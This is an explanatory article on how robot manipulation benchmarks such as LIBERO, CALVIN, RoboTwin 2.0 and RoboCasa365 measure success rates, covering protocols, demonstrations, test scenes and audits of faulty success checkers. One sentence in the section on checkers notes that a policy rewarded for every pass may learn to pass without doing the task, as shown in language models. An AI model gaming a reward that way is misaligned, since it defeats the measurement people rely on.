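# Measuring success rates in robot manipulation benchmarks, and why simulated pick-and-place scores change so quickly

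## What a manipulation benchmark is and what it counts

A robot manipulation benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate or closing a drawer, with a rule that decides whether the robot has done each one. Researchers run the program that controls the robot, called a policy, many times on every task and publish the share of attempts that succeed. Today a policy is usually a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. Many policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are first trained on images and text and then trained further to output robot actions.

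The practice is older than these networks. *VABAR* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces it to physical assembly tests for industrial arms, such as the Cranfield Assembly Benchmark. Shared sets of household objects came later, and then reusable simulated tasks. According to the paper, the established simulated benchmarks mostly involve household pick-and-place, which means grasping an object and setting it down somewhere else.

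Researchers use benchmark scores to choose between methods, and reviewers use them to judge whether a new method is an advance. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) counted 79 papers in March 2026 alone that reported results on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. Robotics companies such as Physical Intelligence publish LIBERO scores for their own models, and people who forecast or govern AI can take these scores as a sign of how fast robots are gaining physical skills.

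### One trial from start to finish

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of 130 tasks for a single simulated Franka arm. Ten of these tasks, grouped as LIBERO-Goal, share the same objects in the same arrangement, so the opening scene looks much the same in all ten and the instruction distinguishes them. One instruction is "put the bowl on the plate". The table also holds a stove, a cabinet and a wine bottle, and other tasks in the group ask for the bowl on the stove or the bottle on the rack.

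A trial, which many papers call a rollout or episode, is one attempt at a task, from one starting state until success or the time limit. LIBERO supplies 50 stored starting states for each task, which differ at most slightly in where the objects stand. To start a trial, the simulator, a physics engine called MuJoCo, loads one of them. *ELMO* (2026), a paper on a new policy, documents a procedure in which the arm then keeps still with its gripper open for ten steps while the scene settles, before the policy takes control.

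According to *LIBERO*, a documentation page for Hugging Face's robot-learning software, the policy receives the instruction, images from two cameras and eight numbers. One camera views the scene and the other sits on the robot's wrist. The eight numbers give the position and orientation of the robot's hand and the state of its gripper. The policy returns seven numbers between −1 and 1. Six shift and rotate the hand, and the seventh opens or closes the gripper.

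LIBERO runs at 20 control steps per second, so each action covers a twentieth of a second of simulated time. The simulator applies the action, computes where the arm and the objects end up, and renders new images, which become the policy's next input. This is called a closed loop. If the gripper nudges the bowl sideways, the next images show the bowl in its new place and the policy can correct for it. Small errors can also grow, because a clumsy movement can lead to a scene unlike anything in the training data.

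Most current policies execute several actions between images. The policy in *MiniWAM* (2026) predicts sixteen actions at a time and executes the first ten before taking new images, so it acts on each view for half a second. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) tested ten VLAs that by default execute between 7 and 50 actions per view. At 50, the arm moves for two and a half seconds based on one view.

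A separate piece of code, the success checker, reads the simulator's internal state, including the exact position of every object. LIBERO expresses each goal as one or more conditions that must all hold; here the only condition is that the bowl is on the plate. RoboVerse, which rebuilt LIBERO's tasks in its own simulation software, defines "on" in its code as above the plate, touching it and horizontally aligned with it. The checker uses no images and ignores how the robot got there. As soon as the condition holds, the simulation stops and the trial counts as a success. Rules like this sometimes count a failure as a success, or a success as a failure.

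If the condition never holds, the trial runs to a time limit, which varies by paper, and counts as a failure. Liu and colleagues allowed 600 steps (30 seconds) for every task. *MiniWAM* allows 400 steps (20 seconds) on LIBERO-Goal. *Flex-π* (2026) uses 300 steps (15 seconds) and reports that the LIBERO leaderboard uses the same limit. A policy that sets the bowl down after 17 seconds fails under the *Flex-π* limit but succeeds under the other two. Some developers derive the limit from the training data. RLinf's documentation page *LIBERO Evaluation* treats the longest recorded example in a group of tasks as the lower bound.

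### From trials to a success rate

The success rate is the number of successful trials divided by the number of trials. In *E0.5* (2026), the policy attempts each task once from each of its 50 stored states. A suite is a named group of ten tasks that researchers score together, so each suite yields 500 trials. Most LIBERO papers report four suites, Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. The policy succeeded in 497 trials on Spatial (99.4%), 497 on Object (99.4%), 493 on Goal (98.6%) and 491 on Long (98.2%), which is 98.9% of all 2,000 trials.

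This count doesn't record how quickly or neatly the policy completes a task. A bowl that lands neatly on the plate after five seconds and a bowl that slides onto it just before the time limit each add one to the total. The suite average also obscures differences between tasks. In the Goal suite, the policy succeeded in 98.6% of trials overall but in 90% (45 of 50) when putting the wine bottle on the cabinet, a task that accounted for five of the suite's seven failures.

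Benchmarks run thousands of trials because the error measured in training is a poor guide to a policy's success rate. These policies learn from demonstrations, which are recorded successful executions by a person or a scripted program. For LIBERO, people steered the simulated arm by hand and recorded 50 demonstrations per task. Training adjusts the network until its actions resemble the recorded ones, and the remaining mismatch is easy to compute. But when Liu and colleagues compared several training methods, the one with the lowest mismatch sometimes had a poor success rate, while another with a high mismatch did better. They attribute this to errors compounding over a trial, which shows up only when the policy runs in closed loop.

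Training also produces many candidate policies, because developers periodically save copies of the network's weights, called checkpoints. Liu and colleagues trained for 50 passes through the demonstrations, ran 20 trials per task after every fifth pass, and kept the checkpoint with the best success rate. Picking the best checkpoint raises scores if the reported result comes from the same trials. When Jiang and colleagues measured the effect on their own small policy, it averaged 97.6% on LIBERO with the best checkpoint for each suite and 95.1% with the last checkpoint.

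A benchmark's protocol is everything fixed about the test besides the policy: the training data, starting states, time limit, number of trials and way of averaging. Hugging Face recommends ten trials per task for LIBERO and *E0.5* uses 50, but both results are reported as LIBERO scores. Ide and colleagues argue that a success rate therefore always describes a model together with the test conditions. They also show that the line between policy and protocol is not always clear. With the same weights, Physical Intelligence's VLA π0.5 succeeded in 85.7% of LIBERO-Object trials when it executed 50 actions between images and in 98.2% when it executed ten.

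### Why the tests run in simulation

Testing on a real robot is slow. Under the leaderboard's time limits, a full LIBERO evaluation of 2,000 trials contains at most 660,000 control steps, or a little over nine hours of arm movement. On a physical robot, somebody would also have to put the objects back after each trial, which at one minute per reset would add 33 hours for each policy. In a simulator, a reset means loading a file, and many trials can run at once on different processors. *ELMO* uses 1,000 simulated LIBERO trials for each trained policy, but its real-robot test has only 25 attempts at pushing an object and 25 at placing one.

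Simulation also makes tests easier to repeat, because two laboratories can load the same stored starting states. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) points out that noise in real tests makes systematic comparison hard. Lighting changes, and nobody puts a bowl back in exactly the same spot.

Simulated trials do not always repeat exactly. Jiang and colleagues ran one LIBERO-Goal task twice with the same policy, starting state and code, changing only the CPU. The simulator's internal numbers differed slightly from the first step. The difference reached the camera images at step 54, the policy's actions at step 58 and the checker's output at step 88. They traced its growth to the contact forces on a bowl during grasping and lifting. Two runs on the same machine matched bit for bit, so a benchmark score is repeatable statistically and sometimes exactly.

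*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists contact-rich movement, motor errors and sensor noise among the things that simulation cannot fully capture. The benchmark pairs simulated tasks with a set of real ones, which outside teams can run remotely on standardised hardware under controlled lighting and layout. How well a simulated score predicts a real one has to be measured, and it differs between benchmarks.

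### The main benchmarks

The benchmarks in the table differ in robot, setting and size. The original *RoboCasa* (2024) simulates 120 kitchens and defines 100 tasks, and papers commonly report results on 24 of them. Nasiriany and colleagues expanded it to 365 tasks and 2,500 training kitchens. For CALVIN, SimplerEnv and RoboTwin 2.0, the table describes the tests as Jiang and colleagues ran them in their audit.

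| Benchmark | Robot and setting | Tasks | Unit of scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | Franka arm in tabletop, kitchen, living-room and study scenes | 130; papers usually score 40, in four suites of ten | Success rate per suite and their mean |
| CALVIN | Franka arm at a table with coloured blocks and a drawer | 34, in chains of five | Average number of tasks completed per chain, out of five |
| SimplerEnv | Simulated copies of two real set-ups, one with a WidowX arm and one with a Google robot | 4 on the WidowX, with a separate set for the Google robot | Success rate |
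| RoboCasa | Mobile robot arm in household kitchens | 100; papers commonly score 24 | Success rate |
| RoboCasa365 | Franka arm on a wheeled base in household kitchens | 365; the standard test uses 50 | Mean success rate |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | Two-armed robot at a table | 50 | Success rate, once in clean and once in randomised scenes |
| RLBench | Franka arm at a table | 100 | Success rate |
| Meta-World | Sawyer arm at a table | 50 | Success rate |
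| BEHAVIOR-1K | Mobile robot in simulated homes | 1,000 everyday activities | Success rate, and the share of goal conditions met |
| RoboLab | Robot arm in simulated scenes | Open-ended: software builds scenes and variations from language | Success rate, and its sensitivity to variations |
| RoboDojo | Two-armed ARX X5 in simulation; three kinds of robot in the real tests | 42 simulated and 18 real | A score and a success rate |

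The units do not convert into one another. CALVIN gives a policy five instructions in a row and ends the chain at the first failure. Suppose a policy completes any single task 90% of the time, independently of the others. Its expected score is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66 + 0.59, or about 3.7 tasks, and it finishes the whole chain only 59% of the time. A paper could therefore report the same policy's score as 90%, 3.7 or 59%. When Jiang and colleagues reran X-VLA, a publicly available VLA, on CALVIN, it averaged 4.17 tasks and finished 709 of 1,000 chains.

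Even when two benchmarks both report a mean success rate, each figure depends on the benchmark's mix of tasks. Of the 50 test tasks in RoboCasa365, 18 need a single skill, such as opening a door, and 32 need several skills in sequence, including 16 that are absent from the training data. Nasiriany and colleagues trained four policies on all the training tasks at once. The best, GR00T N1.5, succeeded in 43.0% of trials on the single-skill tasks, 9.6% on the multi-skill tasks in the training data, and 4.4% on those absent from it. The paper reports the average, 20.0%.

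## Choosing tasks, demonstrations and test scenes

Benchmark designers choose the tasks, who or what records the demonstrations, and where the objects are when a trial begins. These choices determine how closely the test resembles the training data.

### The list of tasks

Liu and colleagues drew LIBERO's tasks from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos of everyday activities with written descriptions. They condensed the descriptions into sentence templates such as "Open ...", filled the templates with objects from the simulator, and wrote a file for each task that lists the objects, their starting regions, and the goal. The method can produce any number of tasks, but the benchmark uses a fixed set, grouped by what changes from one task to the next.

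| Suite | Tasks | What changes from task to task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 10 | Where the target bowl stands; the scene also holds a second, identical bowl | Put the bowl that is next to the ramekin on the plate |
| LIBERO-Object | 10 | Which grocery item goes into the basket | Put the ketchup in the basket |
| LIBERO-Goal | 10 | What to do with the same objects in the same arrangement | Put the wine bottle on the rack |
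| LIBERO-Long | 10 | Scene, objects and goal, mostly in two steps | Put the mug in the microwave and close it |
| LIBERO-90 | 90 | Scene, objects and goal, in shorter tasks | Close the top drawer of the cabinet |

Judging by the task names that RoboVerse lists, 37 of the 40 tasks in the four ten-task LIBERO suites require the robot to pick something up and put it somewhere else. The exceptions are opening a drawer, pushing a plate and turning on a stove, all in LIBERO-Goal.

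Varying one thing at a time helps with diagnosis. A policy that does well on LIBERO-Object and poorly on LIBERO-Spatial can probably grasp things but has trouble finding the place that the instruction describes. The drawback is that a policy can treat only ten instructions as labels. Liu and colleagues replaced the instructions of LIBERO-Long with strings such as "Task 5" and found no significant difference. On a 0-to-1 measure of how well the policy learns each new task, it scored 0.50 with the labels and 0.48 with the real instructions.

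Mees, Hermann and colleagues (2021) set all 34 tasks in *CALVIN* at one desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a switch, a button and three coloured blocks. The tasks, such as lifting the red block or opening the drawer, are short so that five can follow one another. The researchers kept the blocks plain because they thought the control problem was already hard enough. A high score on CALVIN is therefore weak evidence that a policy can handle mugs or bottles.

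To cover a broad range of tasks, the *RoboCasa* team started from eight skills, including pick-and-place, opening doors and turning knobs, and wrote 25 tasks that each need one skill. For longer tasks, they had GPT-4 list common kitchen activities, then had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 propose tasks for each activity. They dropped or repaired proposals with logical flaws and wrote code for 75 tasks. Nasiriany and colleagues used the same method to reach 300 multi-skill tasks. Language models make it easy to think of tasks, but each task still needs its own code for the scene and the success rule, which adds chances for mistakes.

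*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) presents SimplerEnv, a benchmark meant to stand in for tests on real robots, so its choice of tasks was more constrained. The tasks resemble those in the robots' real training data and mostly involve rigid objects, whose physics simulators approximate reasonably well, so they exclude activities such as folding a shirt.

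### What LIBERO was for, and how its use changed

LIBERO's suites were designed to study lifelong learning, in which one policy learns a sequence of tasks and should pick up each new one without forgetting the old ones. In the protocol of Liu and colleagues, the policy trains on the demonstrations for one task, then moves on to the next without full access to the earlier data. After each task, they test it on every task it has learned so far. In LIBERO-Object, moving from ketchup to milk tests whether the policy can reuse what it knows when only the object changes. They chose ten tasks per suite because that is enough to observe forgetting while limiting the computation needed.

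Forgetting was severe with plain sequential training. On LIBERO-Object, one policy averaged a success rate of 0.78 on new tasks while learning them, then lost 0.76 on average as it learned later tasks. LIBERO-90 was intended for pretraining before the ten long tasks, but in the LIBERO experiments this pretraining sometimes made later learning worse.

Liu and colleagues also trained policies on all ten tasks of a suite at once. They treated this as an upper bound for lifelong learning, since a policy that sees all the data together has no earlier tasks to forget. The best of their three networks reached 0.83 on Spatial, 0.78 on Object, 0.82 on Goal and 0.48 on Long.

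In VLA papers, this reference condition became the test itself. Developers usually take a pretrained model, train it further on the demonstrations for all the tasks in a suite, and then test it on the same tasks. Jiang and colleagues describe training one model per suite as standard practice and give OpenVLA, a VLA with seven billion parameters, as an example. They also cite CORAL, a method that trains a separate expert for each task.

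Researchers had good practical reasons for the change. The demonstrations are free to download, one suite takes little computing by the standards of these models, and the score can be compared with dozens of others. But the test no longer measures transfer between tasks. A policy that scores 99% on LIBERO-Spatial has trained on 50 demonstrations for each of the ten bowl locations, so the suite now tests less than its name suggests.

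### Where the demonstrations come from

Most builders start with teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot. LIBERO's demonstrators used a SpaceMouse, a desktop knob they pushed, tilted and twisted to move the robot's hand. Teleoperation works for nearly any task a person can manage through the interface, but it takes a lot of labour. Four operators recorded 50 demonstrations for each of the 25 single-skill tasks in *RoboCasa*, each in a randomly chosen kitchen. The resulting 1,250 demonstrations were too few to train a robot to do most of the tasks, probably because the kitchens and objects varied so much. For RoboCasa365, Nasiriany and colleagues collected 100 demonstrations for each of 300 tasks, totalling 404 hours. They collected another 500 for each of the 50 test tasks, which added 208 hours.

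Mees and colleagues collected teleoperation data without assigning tasks. They gave three untrained people a virtual-reality headset and about six hours in each of four simulated scenes, and told them only to explore without dropping objects from the table. They then used the recorded simulator states to find stretches in which a task had happened, and attached written instructions to 1% of the data. This kind of play is easy to collect and includes fumbles and second attempts, which task demonstrations often lack. However, it contains few examples of some tasks, especially those that are possible only after another task. Jiang and colleagues noticed that many of the labelled stretches also begin partway through the motion. A stretch labelled as lifting a block may start with the gripper already above the block, so a policy trained only on such stretches doesn't learn the approach.

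A scripted expert is a program that produces demonstrations in place of a person. It reads the exact position of every object from the simulator and plans a path for the arm. RoboTwin 2.0 gets its demonstrations this way. A working script can produce as many demonstrations as the builder wants, but somebody has to write one for every task, and any quirks in the script show up in the data. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited seven benchmarks in *Faster and Better?* and found a RoboTwin task in which some instructions specify the left arm for carrying the bread while the matching demonstrations use the right. Training on such pairs teaches a policy to ignore part of the instruction.

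Builders can also use software to generate more demonstrations from human ones. The RoboCasa papers use MimicGen, a program that splits each human demonstration into segments tied to particular objects and adapts them to a new scene. The *RoboCasa* team generated 100,000 extra demonstrations and found that policies trained on them generalised clearly better. Nasiriany and colleagues turned 100 human demonstrations into 10,000 for each of 60 tasks, 1,615 hours in all. Both teams generated data only for single-skill tasks. Since all 10,000 demonstrations of a task come from the same 100, they probably vary the object positions and kitchens more than the way the task is done.

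### Where each trial starts

LIBERO's task files define a starting region for every object. In the example Liu and colleagues print, a bowl can start anywhere in a square five centimetres wide and always faces the same way. A plate has a square of the same size, and a cabinet can shift by two centimetres. LIBERO samples its stored starting states from such regions.

For the WidowX arm, Li and colleagues placed objects on a grid. In the task of putting a spoon on a towel, the spoon starts on one corner of a 15-centimetre square and the towel on another. This gives 12 arrangements, and testing each with two spoon orientations makes 24 trials. The block-stacking task uses squares of two sizes instead of two orientations. For the eggplant task, they instead dropped the eggplant into a sink at random 24 times. Jiang and colleagues used 24 fixed starts for each of the four tasks in their simulated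 tests. A grid covers the table evenly with few trials, and readers can see exactly what it covers. But with only 24 trials, a single success or failure changes a task's score by 4.2 percentage points, and the spoon is tested only on the corners.

Mees and colleagues built CALVIN's chains by generating sequences of five tasks and removing those that were impossible (closing the drawer, then placing something in it), circular (moving the slider right, left and right again) or repetitive (pushing the blue block left, then the red one), which left 1,000. The arm returns to a neutral pose before each chain, because its starting pose could otherwise hint at the task. Their baseline policy, using a fixed camera and a wrist camera, completed 51.8% of single tasks that started from recorded states, but only 34.4% of the first tasks in the chains. The mix of tasks differs between the two tests, so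 the pose may not explain the whole gap. From the second instruction on, each policy starts with the objects where its earlier actions left them, so two policies on the same chain soon face different scenes.

RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboCasa generate scenes with code. According to Jiang and colleagues, RoboTwin's clean scenes have a plain background, a fixed table height and only the objects the task needs on the table. Its randomised scenes vary the background, table height and lighting and add clutter. The usual test runs 100 trials per task in each condition, or 10,000 trials over 50 tasks. RoboCasa builds its 120 kitchens from 10 floor plans and 12 styles, and can also use AI-generated textures for walls, floors, counters and cabinets. The common 24-task test uses far less of this variety, with 50 trials per task in five fixed combinations of floor plan and style and no random textures.

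A large advantage of fixed starting states is that they allow paired comparisons. If two policies face the same 500 starting states, an awkwardly placed bowl is awkward for both, and researchers can compare the outcomes trial by trial. The risk is that a developer who reruns those 500 trials after every change will tend to keep changes that happen to help on them. Jiang and colleagues found little sign of this on LIBERO, where drawing new states from the same regions changed scores by less than a percentage point. CALVIN's fixed block positions mattered much more.

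New random scenes make that kind of tuning harder, but they are difficult to reproduce. Chen and colleagues found in their audit that two RoboCasa runs with the same random seed could generate different kitchens for the same trial. In RoboTwin, the position of the clutter depended on how many trials the program had already run. RoboCasa also sometimes chose the same counter as both the object's starting point and its destination, so the trial counted as a success before the robot moved.

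Saving the generated scenes to a file solves much of this if the file is complete. When Chen and colleagues reloaded successful final states in some RoboCasa tasks, the checker marked them as failures, because the objects had returned to their saved places but the checker was using target positions from another scene. LIBERO stores its states but does not specify a version of its physics engine, and a different version can change the images that the policy receives.

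### How far the test lies from the training data

CALVIN lets researchers choose how much the test scene differs from the training scenes. Its four scenes, A to D, have the same desk, arm and fixed camera, but different textures and different positions for the sliding door, drawer, button and switch. In the D→D split, a policy trains and is tested in scene D. In ABCD→D it trains in all four scenes, and in ABC→D it trains only in A, B and C. Mees and colleagues found that their baseline completed the first instruction of a chain in 48.9% of cases on D→D, 28.2% on ABCD→D and 20.2% on ABC→D. The policy did worse in D when it also trained in the other three scenes than when it trained in D alone.

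That was a weak policy from 2021. In the results that Jiang and colleagues collected in 2026, the best averages were 4.78 tasks out of five on ABC→D and 4.80 on ABCD→D, so the leading policies now perform almost as well in an unseen scene as in one they trained on.

| Test | What the policy trains on | What is new in the test |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, as VLA papers use it | 50 demonstrations of every test task | Object positions, often by a few centimetres |
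| CALVIN, D→D | Play in scene D | Wording of the instructions |
| CALVIN, ABC→D | Play in scenes A, B and C | Wording, textures and the places of door, drawer, button and switch |
| RoboTwin 2.0, as Jiang and colleagues ran it | 50 clean and 500 randomised demonstrations per task | New draws of the same kinds of scene |
| RoboCasa365, training on all tasks at once | 100 demonstrations for each of 300 tasks | For 16 of the 50 test tasks, the task itself |
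| SimplerEnv, WidowX | Usually recordings of a real WidowX robot | The simulator |

Nasiriany and colleagues built RoboCasa365's 2,500 training kitchens by combining 50 styles with 50 floor plans modelled on real homes listed on Zillow, a property website. They set aside ten more kitchens with different appliances and textures. The best policy averaged 20.0% in the test of all-task training, but they ran that test in the training kitchens, so unfamiliar rooms do not explain the low score.

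A test close to the training data is a good way to measure whether a method can learn particular tasks from a given number of demonstrations, and researchers comparing training methods often need only that. Once most methods can learn the tasks, however, their scores cluster near 100% and become hard to tell apart. A test further from the training data leaves more room for improvement, but scores can cluster near zero instead. On the 16 unseen RoboCasa365 tasks, the four policies scored 0.7%, 1.2%, 1.25% and 4.4%, which hardly separates the lowest three.

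Developers can also easily remove the distance between training and test scenes when a benchmark does not restrict training data. SimplerEnv has no such restriction, and Jiang and colleagues got close to its best published score by training small policies on demonstrations they had scripted around the test grid. They conclude that difficulty should come from broad variation in objects and scenes, since a developer can always close a gap by collecting data next to the test. That advice seems right but incomplete, because variation alone does not keep a test hard for long if the training data contain the same variation. RoboTwin's randomised scenes vary a great deal, but the best policy in Jiang and colleagues' audit scored 96.1% there and 95.8% in the clean scenes.

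### A worked design for ten pick-and-place tasks

Suppose a laboratory wants to measure whether a policy can pick up a named object and put it in a named place. It could pair each of five objects with each of two destinations, for a total of ten tasks, and make the other choices as follows.

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Robot and simulator | One simulated Franka arm at one table, 20 control steps per second, exact versions of the physics engine and renderer stated |
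| Policy inputs | Instruction, one scene camera, one wrist camera, position of the hand and gripper |
| Tasks | Mug, bowl, soup can, butter box or ketchup bottle, each to the plate or the basket |
| Instructions | Ten wordings per task for training, five different ones for the test |
| Demonstrations | 50 per task by teleoperation, each from its own random layout: 500 in all |
| Other training data | Allowed, but developers list it and say whether any comes from this simulator |
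| Layouts | All five objects and both destinations in every scene, anywhere in a 40 by 60 cm area and at any rotation; the generator rejects overlaps |
| Start of a trial | Arm in a neutral pose |
| Public test | 50 stored layouts, each used for all ten tasks: 500 trials |
| Fresh test | 50 new layouts from the same generator, drawn after developers submit their weights and then published: 500 trials |
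| Changed test | The public layouts with different object models and a different table surface: 500 trials |
| Time limit | 15 seconds |
| Reporting | A separate success rate for each test, and the outcome of every trial |

Using each layout for all ten tasks tests whether a policy follows the instruction. The opening images are identical across the tasks, so a policy that ignores the words and moves one object to one place can succeed in at most one of the ten trials. The short time limit leaves little room for moving a second object in the hope that it is the right one, though it also cuts off some legitimate second attempts. Sharing layouts reduces variety, since the public test's 500 trials use only 50 arrangements of the table.

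Pairing every object with every destination helps to locate failures. If a policy scores 80% overall, with 98% on the five basket tasks and 62% on the five plate tasks, it can evidently find and grasp all five objects but has trouble setting them down on a plate. This would be harder to infer from ten unrelated tasks.

Demonstrations for the RoboCasa365 test tasks average about 30 seconds each, so 500 of that length would total only a little over four hours of recorded motion, not counting failed attempts. Fifty per task may be too few, as it was in RoboCasa, but here the policy has to handle one table instead of 120 kitchens. The three tests together involve at most six and a quarter hours of simulated arm movement per policy. The fresh test requires more simulation over time, because researchers must rerun the older policies on each new set of layouts to compare them with newer ones.

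## Writing the rule that decides success

A success rate is the fraction of trials that the success checker passes, so the checker's mistakes directly affect the score. Designers usually know that a checker accepts the demonstrations. RoboTwin 2.0, for instance, tests a policy only on starting states from which a scripted expert passes. But policies reach many states that experts don't, because they stop halfway, knock things over, or finish the task in a way that nobody demonstrated.

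### How a checker reaches a verdict

*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a checker's work into three steps: measuring something in the simulator, testing conditions on the measurements, and deciding when the verdict is final. In RoboTwin's "place object stand" task, the robot must put an object, such as a computer mouse, on a stand. The checker reads the positions of the object and the stand and the last command sent to each gripper. It returns success if the object is within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and both commands are "open". As in LIBERO, the trial ends at the first state that passes.

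The success conditions contain numbers that are not in the instruction. *OpenRUA* (2026), a paper on robots controlled by coding agents, lists several from LIBERO. A drawer counts as open only after moving more than 140 of a possible 160 mm. One object counts as on another only if their reference points lie within 30 mm of each other. A mug's reference point is 18 mm from its centre, towards the handle, so a mug that looks centred is already off by more than half the tolerance.

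Rules like these need exact object positions, which a physics engine supplies but a camera can only estimate. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) therefore treat them as a tool for simulation in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour. Because the rules take almost no compute to run, developers also use them to filter generated demonstrations and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from the outcomes of its own attempts. An error in a rule can therefore distort training as well as the score. A policy rewarded for every pass may learn to pass without doing the task, although Wan and colleagues know of this being shown only in language models so far.

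A checker can accept a trial in which the robot did not carry out the instruction (a phantom success) or reject one in which the robot did (a silent failure).

### An audit of 142 tasks

Song and colleagues looked for both errors in 142 tasks from RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo, using SimAudit, a pipeline built on language models. For each task, a model first writes down what the instruction requires without seeing the code, then what the checker accepts based only on the code. It then proposes up to four states in which the two should conflict and predicts whether the checker will accept each one.

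This produced 568 proposed states. For each one, the model wrote a short program to create the state in the simulator, using ordinary robot motions where possible, and ran the unmodified checker. The checker gave the predicted verdict in 183 cases. A second model then looked at pictures from several cameras, without seeing the code, and judged whether the robot had done the task. It rejected about two thirds of these cases, often because the state could arise only if the program teleported an object into place.

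After removing duplicates, Song and colleagues had found 61 defects in 49 tasks, of which 40 were phantom successes and 21 were silent failures. Two human annotators confirmed all 61 and found no real defects in a sample of 50 rejected cases, so false alarms seem rare. The pipeline may still have missed defects, because it tests only the disagreements that the model proposes, so 61 is best read as a minimum. The audit averaged $0.78 in model calls and 18 minutes per task, which makes it practical to run before releasing a benchmark.

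| Cause | Defects | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition: the checker omits something the instruction requires | 17 | Phantom success | In "shake bottle", lifting the bottle 3 cm without shaking it passes |
| Proxy signal: the checker reads a stand-in for the physical state | 16 | 10 phantom successes, 6 silent failures | A mouse still in the gripper, 21 cm above its stand, counts as placed once the robot sends the open command |
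| Unstated requirement: the checker adds a condition | 15 | Silent failure | In "pick dual bottles", the robot picks up both bottles but fails because they are not at the centre of the table |
| Loose geometry: the accepted region is too large | 10 | Phantom success | A straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as inside it |
| Transient success: the verdict comes too early | 3 | Phantom success | Three blocks stacked with an overhang pass, and the stack is falling within 60 milliseconds |

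The three benchmarks have different kinds of checker errors. In RoboCasa365, 17 of the 18 defects are phantom successes. Many come from shared helper functions that test only contact and horizontal distance, so fruit beside an overturned colander counts as inside it. In RoboDojo, nine of the 12 are silent failures, often because the checker accepts only one orientation of an object that looks the same after a half turn, such as the digit 8. Checker errors can therefore lower simulated scores as well as inflate them.

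RoboTwin has 20 phantom successes and 11 silent failures, and about half of these defects occur because the checkers read the gripper command instead of the fingers. They treat a command above 0.8 as a release and one below 0.2 as a grasp, so a cup standing on its coaster fails if the last command was 0.7, even when the arm has moved away.

Some of the phantom successes are less serious than they look. In ten RoboTwin defects, the benchmark recorded a success while the robot still held the object. When Song and colleagues let these trials continue with the gripper command at "open", the object ended up in the right place every time. But a policy that would have stopped without releasing the object also gets a success, and the recorded trial isn't enough to distinguish it from one that would have gone on to release the object.

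### What the errors do to published scores

Song and colleagues repaired the checkers and scored the same trials of published policies with both versions. The table shows seven of the policies.

| Benchmark | Policy | Original checker | Repaired checker | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | LingBot-VA | 93.1% | 90.0% | 3.1% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | X-VLA | 64.9% | 61.6% | 4.7% |
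| RoboTwin 2.0 | π0.5 | 46.2% | 42.3% | 5.6% |
| RoboCasa365 | GR00T N1.5 | 41.2% | 38.8% | 2.4% |
| RoboCasa365 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 38.2% | 34.8% | 6.1% |
| RoboDojo | Rex-M1 | 35.5% | 40.0% | 4.5% |
| RoboDojo | VPP | 30.0% | 39.1% | 9.1% |

Scores fell on RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboCasa365 and rose on RoboDojo, though two policies on RoboCasa365 kept all their verdicts. The order of the policies stayed the same on each benchmark, but some gaps between them changed. On RoboDojo, Rex-M1's lead over VPP shrank from 5.5 points to 0.9, a difference of one trial.

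The RoboTwin results cover all 50 tasks. The RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo results cover only tasks with known defects (13 and 11 respectively), so they overstate the effect on a full benchmark score. VPP's 9.1% on RoboDojo is ten of 110 trials. If the verdicts on its trials for the other 31 tasks stayed the same, with ten trials each, the change across the whole benchmark would be ten in 420, or 2.4%.

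Success rates on single tasks changed much more than the averages. In "click bell", the RoboTwin checker relies on the simulator's contact reports, which can register a touch when the gripper is as much as 2 cm from the bell. X-VLA often stopped above the bell, and its success rate fell from 95% to 20% after the checker was fixed. π0.5 lost all of its successes on this task, while LingBot-VA lost none. Because the average covers 50 tasks, X-VLA's 75-point drop on this one lowered its average by 1.5 points, nearly half of its total drop.

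Repairing the checker had the opposite effect on "Move stapler pad". Evo-1, another VLA, had no successes under the original checker but succeeded in most trials under the repaired one, because it had been placing the stapler a few degrees off an angle that the original checker required but the instruction didn't specify. An average over 50 tasks can still be roughly right despite errors like these, but a claim that one policy is better at pressing buttons may be wrong.

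### When the instruction and the checker disagree

Some methods speed up a VLA by approximating its computation, which should not make it more capable, yet the faster versions sometimes scored higher than the original. This prompted an audit by Chen and colleagues, who compared π0.5 with three such versions and traced some of the gains to the success checkers.

In RoboTwin's "place shoe" task, the instruction is only to put the shoe on the mat, but the checker also requires the toe to point left, as in the demonstrations. The original policy sometimes put the shoe down facing right and failed. When Chen and colleagues accepted both directions, the original policy's success rate rose from 65% to 74% and the fastest version's rose from 68% to 69%.

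"Put bottles dustbin" has the opposite fault. One of the faster versions knocked a bottle off the table without grasping it, and the checker recorded a success when the bottle rolled into the bin's target region. Chen and colleagues added a condition that the gripper must have been above the bin in the 250 milliseconds before the bottle arrived. The original policy's success rate stayed at 24%, while the faster version's fell from 28% to 22%.

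The evidence that these checkers misjudge trials is stronger than the evidence about which policy is better. The gaps between policies are only two to five points, which could easily be chance if each figure rests on about 100 trials, as the whole percentages suggest. Changing the checker can move a single policy's score by more than that. In "handover block", some instructions say only to grab the red block with the left arm, but the checker also requires the robot to pass the block to the other arm and set it down. Scoring only the instructed step raised the original policy's success rate from 18% to 29%.

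Training can hide a requirement missing from the instruction, because a policy can learn it from demonstrations. *OpenRUA* tests a coding agent, Claude Code, without demonstrations. The agent receives the instruction and the robot's sensor data and writes its own control programs. Of its 413 failures across three simulated benchmarks, 79 came from thresholds or regions that the instruction did not state, and 19 from checkers that contradicted the instruction.

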